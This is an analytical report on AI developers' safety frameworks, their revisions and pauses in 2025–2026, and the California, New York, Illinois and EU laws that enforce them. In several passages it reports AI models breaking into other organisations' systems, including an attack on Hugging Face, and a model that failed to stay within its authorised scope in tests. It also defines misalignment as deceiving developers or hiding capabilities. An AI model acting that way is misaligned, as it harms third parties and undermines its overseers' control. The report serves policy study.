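Outsiders can establish whether a document exists, when it appeared and what it says, which is enough to show that Mistral missed the Seoul deadline. They can also see when a company promises to publish something and then doesn't. xAI committed in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, but SaferAI points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card.

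Documents are much weaker evidence of whether the promised precautions work. SaferAI gives credit for a clearly defined threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model in time, and for a commitment to outside audits even if the auditors are incompetent. It also warns that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly to improve their reputations. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

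A promise to give something to a particular recipient is easier to verify, because the recipient knows whether it arrived. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

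None of these methods shows what a company would have done without the pledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that each signatory publish a report six months after it makes a commitment, listing what it did for each pledge and stating whether it changed anything as a result. Companies would have a reason to exaggerate the changes. But if a company had to name a specific test or rule and the date it began, employees and journalists could at least check whether it already existed when the company signed.

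## What happened when following a safety framework became costly?

Many of the promises that outsiders can check, such as publishing a document by a certain date, cost a developer little to keep. A promise to withhold a model can cost far more, because customers may go to a rival in the meantime. Between April 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both rewrote promises that might have become expensive, but both also stopped or postponed valuable work.

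### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added the clause described earlier, which lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI argued that such a release would raise the risk to everyone and limit what its own precautions could achieve. If people can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, a refusal from OpenAI's model prevents less harm.

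OpenAI wrote in its public announcement that "we may adjust our requirements" and then listed its conditions for doing so. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

The condition that OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival is weaker than it sounds. Suppose two careful companies, Marlow and another, both have a clause like OpenAI's and block 99% of dangerous requests, while a careless developer blocks 50%. Marlow could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the careless developer. The other careful company could then cite Marlow and drop to 65%. OpenAI's other main condition, that a change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, should prevent these reductions, but OpenAI itself judges whether a change meets it.

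When OpenAI wrote the clause, adding it was no burden, and following the old rule had not yet become one. The clause described something that another developer "might" do. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any use of the clause. When it later had to decide what to do with a dangerous model of its own, it cited that model's capabilities, not a rival's release.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

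Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025, set out what the company would do if a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could provide. It could first use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, it would replace the model with a less capable one, or delete the model's weights if it could not protect them from theft. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the stronger security was in place.

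But a footnote contained an exception. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The exception was in some ways broader than OpenAI's, since Anthropic could lower its requirements before the rival reached the threshold and did not have to promise to remain more protective.

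Version 3.0 of February 2026 replaced the pledge to pause with the narrower commitments described earlier, which depend on what competitors do. Anthropic said its previous policy had applied "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. Given the footnote, that overstates how strict the old policy was, but the change was still large because an exception for unusual circumstances had become the basis of the whole policy.

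Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to implement the safeguards for more capable models. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible".

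The last reason explains why Anthropic could not promise those safeguards, but not why it could not promise to stop, since a company that cannot secure a model can still decline to train it. Being unable to provide the safeguards is a reason to drop the pause only if a long pause is unacceptable, and Anthropic relied on its point about competitors to argue that it was. An executive likewise told TIME, in a remark relayed by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

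The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that safety commitments from any AI developer are worthless, and many expected Anthropic to make some effort from then on, but not enough to interfere much with its business.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and it followed its own procedure for doing so. It also admitted that a careless rival had not yet forced it to choose. It therefore did not train a forbidden model and then change the rules to excuse itself. But a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it applies when pausing is unattractive, and Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected that time to come. The critics are right that this makes similar promises less credible. Anthropic could have avoided the embarrassment by defining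 the future safeguards so loosely that it could always meet them, but it says it rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Withdrawing the promise openly at least tells others that they cannot rely on the pause.

International norms had little visible influence on Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. In version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic wrote that the policy "helps satisfy" its White House and Seoul commitments. Version 3.0 removed both that statement and the pledge.

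### Why the frameworks keep changing

Both companies revise their frameworks for many reasons. The table lists each revision from October 2024 to July 2026, with its most relevant changes.

| Date | Revision | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Full tests every six months instead of every three | Frequent testing left less time for thorough testing |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Capabilities do not fall into neat levels |
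| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | OpenAI may lower safeguards after a rival's release | A rival could raise the risk for everyone |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft is not the main danger |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Pledge to pause removed; regular risk reports added | One developer cannot control the overall risk |
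| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Clearer statement that Anthropic may pause when not required to | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | None in the change log |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Closer match to the threat |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely |

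Companies explained only two of the nine revisions mainly by what competitors might do. Companies do not always give their real reasons, but some of the other explanations are believable because they are unflattering. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also failed to design its tests in one area to show that a model would stay below a threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale, a safety margin the policy required. The new version allowed more time between tests and dropped the fixed margin.

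These failures were small, and Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily. It had some reason to think that the old rules encouraged rushed work. But a company that responds to a missed requirement by relaxing it will comply more often without becoming any safer. Not all of the revisions relaxed requirements, since version 3.2 gave the trust more control over outside review.

### Stronger safeguards in May 2025

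Anthropic had earlier followed its policy when doing so required real work. Under the rules then in force, if it could not show that a new model was far enough below the thresholds, it had to treat the model as having crossed them. In May 2025 it activated its stronger ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models, mainly to stop people with modest skills and resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

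To meet the standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. It also had to protect the model's weights against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. It expected this level of security to require about 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. Anthropic later described the costs as "reasonable".

This is among the better evidence that a framework can affect what a company does. Anthropic wrote the rule for inconclusive tests before it had the model, and then followed the rule. Anthropic also says that the policy led it to develop better safeguards than it otherwise would have. That is a company's account of its own motives, but it appears in a document where Anthropic admits that several other parts of the plan had failed.

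Anthropic may have wanted to prevent its models from helping terrorists even without the framework, and some other developers have since introduced similar classifiers. Anthropic also loosened the security standard in the same month that it activated it. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not cover were the most sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 of the framework excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, which is more likely than theft. The argument is sensible, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have made the change if it had already been able to stop such insiders.

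The safeguards did not require Anthropic to abandon a product or fall far behind its rivals. The case shows that the company would make a moderate sacrifice to follow its policy. This is consistent with its later decision to withdraw a promise that might have required a much larger sacrifice.

### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

By early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had responded by halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model learns by trial and error) for several weeks.

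The policy then in force did not clearly require this, because the two delay commitments described earlier did not clearly apply and Anthropic had otherwise said only that it would strongly consider a pause. Anthropic therefore did more than it had promised, which is the opposite of ceremonial adoption.

The pauses are evidence against the prediction that Anthropic would do nothing that interfered with its business. They are weaker evidence that the framework constrains the company, because any company that has just discovered a fault in its testing has good reasons to stop and fix it. Anthropic's customers and the organisations affected would have expected the same from a company with no framework. The pauses also covered only part of Anthropic's work, so they probably cost less than stopping the development of a new model would have.

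### OpenAI pauses and then releases Astra

OpenAI faced a more direct test of its written rules. On the evening of 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day. Fiegerman (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* that the company was pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model.

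OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, but its framework did not yet clearly require it to. The clause on halting development applies to a model that has reached the Critical threshold. For a model that is only forecast to reach it, OpenAI must add safeguards during development. Restricting work to activities with better security fits that rule fairly well.

OpenAI also slowed the training of other models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes this to the recent security incident involving the company's models and the early evidence about Astra. For two weeks, OpenAI paused training intended to prepare its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

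On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) called Astra the first model the company had placed at this level and said it needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra with limits on its cyber capabilities. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) noted that the release came only a month after the pause.

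This sequence is broadly consistent with the framework, which allows OpenAI to release even a Critical model once it judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. However, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it did not do so. The 2025 version left the safeguards for Critical models to be specified later, and OpenAI was still rewriting the document in November 2026. OpenAI may have set adequate standards elsewhere, but outsiders could not check its decision against a standard in the framework itself.

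The known consequences for OpenAI were interrupted training, work on safeguards, and a delay of about four weeks between the first warning and the release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might also affect customers by mistaking legitimate activity for misuse and slowing or stopping tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. When a developer used Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, a flagged task would stop. A company that cared only about selling the model would have avoided these delays and disruptions.

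OpenAI cited its own Preparedness Framework to explain its decisions, and the threshold seems to have mattered. It gave employees a definite question to answer about Astra, and OpenAI had already told the public what a positive answer would mean. But a model this good at hacking could also threaten OpenAI, whose own infrastructure is among the possible targets listed in the framework. The earlier incident had also brought public attention and possible legal consequences. For these reasons, OpenAI might well have tightened its security even without the framework, though it could more easily have done so quietly and released Astra sooner.

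Chief executive Sam Altman made clear on the day of the announcement that the delay was meant to be short. He wrote that OpenAI was working to make Astra generally available and opposed keeping powerful models "to a chosen few". The case therefore shows that OpenAI would accept a delay of weeks, but not what it would have done if adequate safeguards had taken a year.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

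OpenAI's next decision was open-ended. In late September it pulled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor model, after widespread security worries, according to Hale's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had planned a public release in October but that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shortly before, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

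The decision fits the framework. Before OpenAI releases a dangerous model, it must be satisfied that the model will not cause severe harm on its own. It can argue, for example, that the model consistently follows instructions and that those instructions rule out the harm. OpenAI could hardly argue this about a model that exceeded its authority in tests. The framework did not necessarily forbid a release, though, because OpenAI could have relied on other protections instead, such as close monitoring or restricted permissions.

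Giving up a planned launch was the largest sacrifice among these cases, since OpenAI had apparently built the model and chosen a month for its release. But OpenAI still had a leading product because it could continue to sell the original Astra. Its commercial interests may also have favored the same decision as its safety rules, since many customers would not want a model that exceeds its authority. For example, a business that asks an AI agent to update one database does not want it to change another. OpenAI later added the formal safety reviews described earlier, which suggests that it considered its existing procedures insufficient.

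### Does competition wear commitments down?

The argument from competition has a commercial version and a safety version. In the commercial version, rivals make a promise more expensive to keep. Suppose a month's delay costs the developer Marlow $10 million if its rivals also wait, but $30 million if one of them launches first. If breaking its promise to wait has an expected penalty of $12 million, Marlow will wait only when its rivals do. All the developers may therefore launch, even if each would have waited had the others done so.

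Anthropic defended version 3.0 of its framework on safety grounds, arguing that a pause by one company may not protect anyone. Suppose three developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for an overall risk of about 5.9%. If one stops, the risk falls to about 4%, even though the others continue. Anthropic's conclusion therefore holds only if losing the careful company's research and influence makes the other two more dangerous. If the risk from each rose to about 3%, the overall risk would return to about 5.9% and the pause would have achieved nothing. This could happen, but Anthropic did not estimate the size of the effect, and a company that wants to continue has an obvious reason to believe it is large.

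The next table compares the cases.

| Decision | Did the text in force require it? | Main known cost | Did the company cite rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | No | Criticism | Yes |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Yes | Security staff and new classifiers | No |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | No | Loss of trust among close observers | Yes |
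| Anthropic's pauses, summer 2026 | Not clearly | Several weeks of some training and testing | No |
| OpenAI's handling of Astra, August–September 2026 | Largely | About four weeks' delay, and limits on the product | No |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Possibly | A planned launch | No |

The revisions support the argument. Both companies added exceptions based on what competitors do, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. The acts of restraint are harder to explain. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. A few months later, OpenAI delayed its most advanced model and then withheld that model's successor, even though no law required its rivals to wait.

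These facts may be compatible because competition weakens promises about the future more than it prevents a company from responding to a danger it has already seen. An open-ended pause could make a developer lose its position in the industry, whereas the Astra delay lasted weeks. The security incidents also affected several leading developers at about the same time, so each may have had less to gain by hurrying. Some of the harm would also fall on the companies themselves, as with accidents in the chemical industry. These reasons would not apply to a developer that had to pause for a year because it alone had discovered a risk to strangers, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

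Competition may also get too much of the blame. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to frontier developers' voluntary commitments, and judged that the voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design. He warned that his comparison could not separate the effects of weak design from those of more capable AI systems. The effects of weak design and competition are similarly hard to separate here. Even a company with no rivals would be tempted to rewrite an inconvenient rule if its own board could approve the change. Anthropic's relaxed testing schedule, for example, can be explained without competition.

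If competition is the main problem, developers should find it easier to make and keep a promise together than alone. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Later that month leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, signed a joint pledge with President Trump. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, they promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

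None of the four points commits a company to pause or withhold a model, and the signatories agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Outside auditors might make it harder for a company to hide a problem, but a developer that stopped to fix one would have no assurance that the other five would wait. No Chinese developer signed, and Chinese state media had already objected to Amodei's proposal because a global safety framework without China "is not quite global".

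## Which laws require AI developers to follow their own frameworks?

Since January 2026, California law has required the largest AI developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect later. The European Union imposes safety duties directly, and a voluntary code lets developers use a framework to show that they comply.

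### Enforcing a promise instead of setting a rule

A legislature could set the safety rule itself, for example by banning the release of any model that scores above 60% on a particular test of biological knowledge. Developers would know exactly what the law required, but the test could be out of date within a year, and few legislators would know whether 60% was the right limit.

The three states require a developer to write a framework, publish it, follow it, and avoid misleading anyone about whether it does. Suppose a developer's framework promises two biological tests before each release, but the developer runs only one. No state law requires two tests, but the developer has broken the law because it promised two. If it had promised only one, running one would have been enough to comply.

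Such a law increases obligation and delegation, two of Abbott and Snidal's three dimensions, because the framework becomes binding and a public official can act on a breach. The company still decides the third, how precise the framework is. In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a stricter version in which companies would write their own rules but a regulator would have to approve them. None of the three states requires approval of a developer's framework.

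### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes California as the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers of these models need a framework only if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A start-up that trains a frontier model with investors' money but has revenue below that threshold doesn't need a framework, though it must still report serious incidents and publish basic information about the model.

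The framework must address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack in which a human criminal closely directs the model may therefore fall outside the definition, even if it causes that much harm.

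SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The first is incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This clause brings international norms into the law only weakly, because it names no standard and requires the developer to describe its approach, not to adopt a standard. OpenAI's statement that its Governance Framework is "informed by" ISO 42001 might be enough to comply. A company that writes a specific standard into its framework must then follow it, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

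SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and to say how far outside evaluators took part, before or when it releases a new frontier model. The Seoul commitments set no such deadline, so Google could arguably keep to their wording while publishing nothing on Gemini 2.5 Pro for several weeks after releasing it. SB 53 exempts models that a developer shares mainly to develop or evaluate them. Google called its release experimental, but a model that anyone could use would be hard to fit into that exemption.

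Developers give some information only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

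The definition of such an incident is narrow. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most categories require injury or a catastrophe, and nobody is known to have been physically hurt. The attack would probably qualify only if the models had deceived OpenAI, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, to get round its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

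The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and a large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. If an employee proves that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These rules should raise the chance that someone exposes a broken promise.

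The loss a developer faces if exposed is a weaker deterrent. A large developer that fails to follow its framework faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. If postponing a launch as promised would lose Marlow a $30 million customer, one penalty could not change its decision even if detection were certain. Fortune (2026) reported in August that stricter security for evaluating and training models had required "substantial engineering work" at OpenAI, so a real safeguard may well cost more than the fine for omitting it.

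SB 53 doesn't define "violation", so the Attorney General might be able to count each skipped test or each day as a separate one. A court ruling that a company broke its framework could also hurt the company more than the penalty, because customers and investors would have firmer evidence to react to than a campaigner's accusation. Nobody has the authority to make such a ruling about the Seoul pledges, so companies can dispute what their pledges mean.

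### How much can a developer still change?

A developer can weaken its own commitments by amending its framework. If the change is material, SB 53 requires the developer to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification and doesn't require anyone to approve it.

Suppose Marlow learns on 1 March that a new model exceeds the company's threshold for release. On 3 March the directors raise the threshold, on 5 March Marlow releases the model, and on 2 April it publishes the new framework with a paragraph explaining the change. Marlow appears to have followed the rule on amendments, and the law would not have stopped the release. Marlow would still have had to publish the model's risk assessments on 5 March, so a careful reader might have noticed that the result didn't fit the old framework. It would also have broken the law if it had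 misled people about which rules it was following.

A framework also doesn't have to contain a promise to stop. A developer has to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it can write that senior managers will weigh the risks and benefits. Marlow could release a dangerous model and still comply fully with such a clause, as long as its senior managers had met to weigh the risks and benefits first.

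Developers may also be able to choose which of their promises become binding by keeping their voluntary policies separate from the documents they write for regulators, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. It is uncertain whether courts would accept this separation, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also describes the voluntary policies. Even if courts did accept it, the ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk also applies outside the compliance document.

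These freedoms limit the law's effect, but it is still useful. A company can no longer lawfully publish a strict framework while following a looser one in private. It has to follow the strict text or weaken it in public, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Like the court rulings discussed earlier, the law could discourage ambitious promises, but unlike them, it requires every large developer to publish a framework.

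### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over a developer's compliance came within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards when a model is rated High for cybersecurity. Some of these guard against misalignment, which includes a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without these misalignment safeguards.

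OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that the model lacked this ability.

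Critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project said OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies.

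Calvin's point about timing is the strongest part of the case against OpenAI. If a company can wait until a model triggers an inconvenient clause to explain what its framework meant, its duty to follow the framework means very little. But the law demands little even when a company acts in time. OpenAI could have added "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" to its framework before the release, given a reason, and shipped the same model with the same safeguards. That would have largely removed the alleged violation without making anyone safer. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, similarly called the episode "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 sets such a low floor.

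OpenAI's reading might also protect it against one charge but not another. SB 53 excuses an inaccurate statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but the law has no such excuse for failing to follow a framework. If a judge found OpenAI's reading reasonable but wrong, the company could escape liability for saying it had complied and still face a penalty for not complying.

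The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. After the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

The formal steps California later announced concerned that attack and related risks, not specifically the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The state opened a formal investigation in September and then demanded more information from OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November it sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. The next section covers that case.

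### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amendment brought the law closer to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasises that all three states use the same core template. The table is based on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the text of SB 53.

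| Point | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Who needs a framework | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California |
| National and international standards | Describe how the company "approaches" incorporating them | Describe "in detail" how the company "handles" incorporating them | The same as California |
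| Follow the published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Material changes | Publish with a justification within 30 days | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining or reasonably believing that one occurred | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
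| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Who can sue for that penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

New York's law could become more demanding over time because a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to carry out the act and consider additional reporting requirements. The large developers fund the office, which can fine a company $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement identifying the company, its main owners and its contacts. The office does not approve frameworks, but its staff could learn enough from incident reports and regular risk summaries to ask better questions than a court that sees only one case.

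The audit requirement is Illinois' largest addition, and Latham & Watkins finds nothing like it in the other two states' laws. A developer must hire an outside auditor in which it has no financial interest and cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material deviations from the law's requirements, which include following the framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

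An auditor could therefore discover that Marlow ran one biological test after promising two, which outsiders would otherwise learn only from a leak. But the auditor does not have to decide whether two tests are enough, so Marlow could pass every year with a framework that protects nobody. This weakness may explain why audits of Responsible Care had no measurable effect on emissions. The Illinois audits have one advantage over those, because a published deviation can lead to a lawsuit by the state. However, they also give a developer another reason to make promises that are easy to keep.

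OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, and it passed the House unanimously. The companies may want credible outside checks. They may also have supported the bill because it adds little burden for them, since they already had frameworks and could afford auditors, while it imposes the same duties on competitors that had published less.

The state laws may not last in their present form. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California's Attorney General says he has already opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

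### The European route

The EU's AI Act sets duties that don't depend on what a developer has promised. Since 2 August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models must document them, give information to businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

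These duties are general, so the act provides for a code of practice that explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to write a framework, follow it, keep it up to date and give the Commission's AI Office access to it. They also agree to set criteria for acceptable risk and to proceed with a model only if its risks meet those criteria.

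Signing the code is voluntary and doesn't replace the law, but developers that must obey the act have practical reasons to sign. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies with the act, so it knows in advance what officials will look for. A company that refuses must show by other adequate means that it complies, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

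When the duties began in August 2025, the signatories of the whole code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. The leading Chinese developers did not sign. Meta also refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta had accepted the Seoul commitments and published its framework on time, so it was apparently willing to make safety promises but not to have a regulator judge them by this code.

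Mistral missed the Seoul deadline but signed the EU code. The code mainly requires a company to give its framework to officials. The company has to publish only a summary, and only if that is needed to deal with the risks. A signatory may therefore have a framework that the public has never seen.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, so the first fine is likely to take many months. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

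The EU also gives developers less room to weaken their own rules. In California, Marlow could raise its threshold, publish a reason and comply with the weaker rule. In the EU, officials could argue that the new threshold leaves a systemic risk unreduced, and that Marlow has broken the act even though it followed its framework. The effectiveness of this power depends on how well officials can judge the tests, and they will usually know less about a new model than the company that built it.

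### Did the model come from Seoul or from the companies?

California's SB 53 includes a finding that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" the use and publication of frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers report consistently enough. The RAISE Act repeats this finding almost word for word, and neither law mentions the Seoul commitments.

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader California bill than SB 53 that was intended to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models, and convened a group of experts. They published their report in June 2025. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to implement the report with a "very light-touch approach", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) also traces key elements of the law to it. A California Legislature analysis lists three advocacy groups as the source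 of SB 53. One was Calvin's organisation, Encode, so when he criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex he was defending a law that Encode had helped to promote.

The Seoul pledges may have influenced SB 53. Their main subjects, from thresholds to the role of outsiders, are all among the ten subjects in SB 53. Several companies also published their first frameworks just before the Seoul deadline in February 2025, so the summit had helped spread the practice by the time legislators called it an industry best practice later that year. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published frameworks before the summit opened, and legislators could have found most of the same subjects in those frameworks.

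Company practice and the Seoul summit probably both contributed to the state laws, with company practice as the more direct source. Companies' existing frameworks provided a working example, the summit gave more companies a reason to adopt their own, and legislators then made frameworks compulsory for large developers. The state laws are therefore a real case of non-binding norms becoming binding law, though the evidence doesn't show that California would have passed a different law without the summit.

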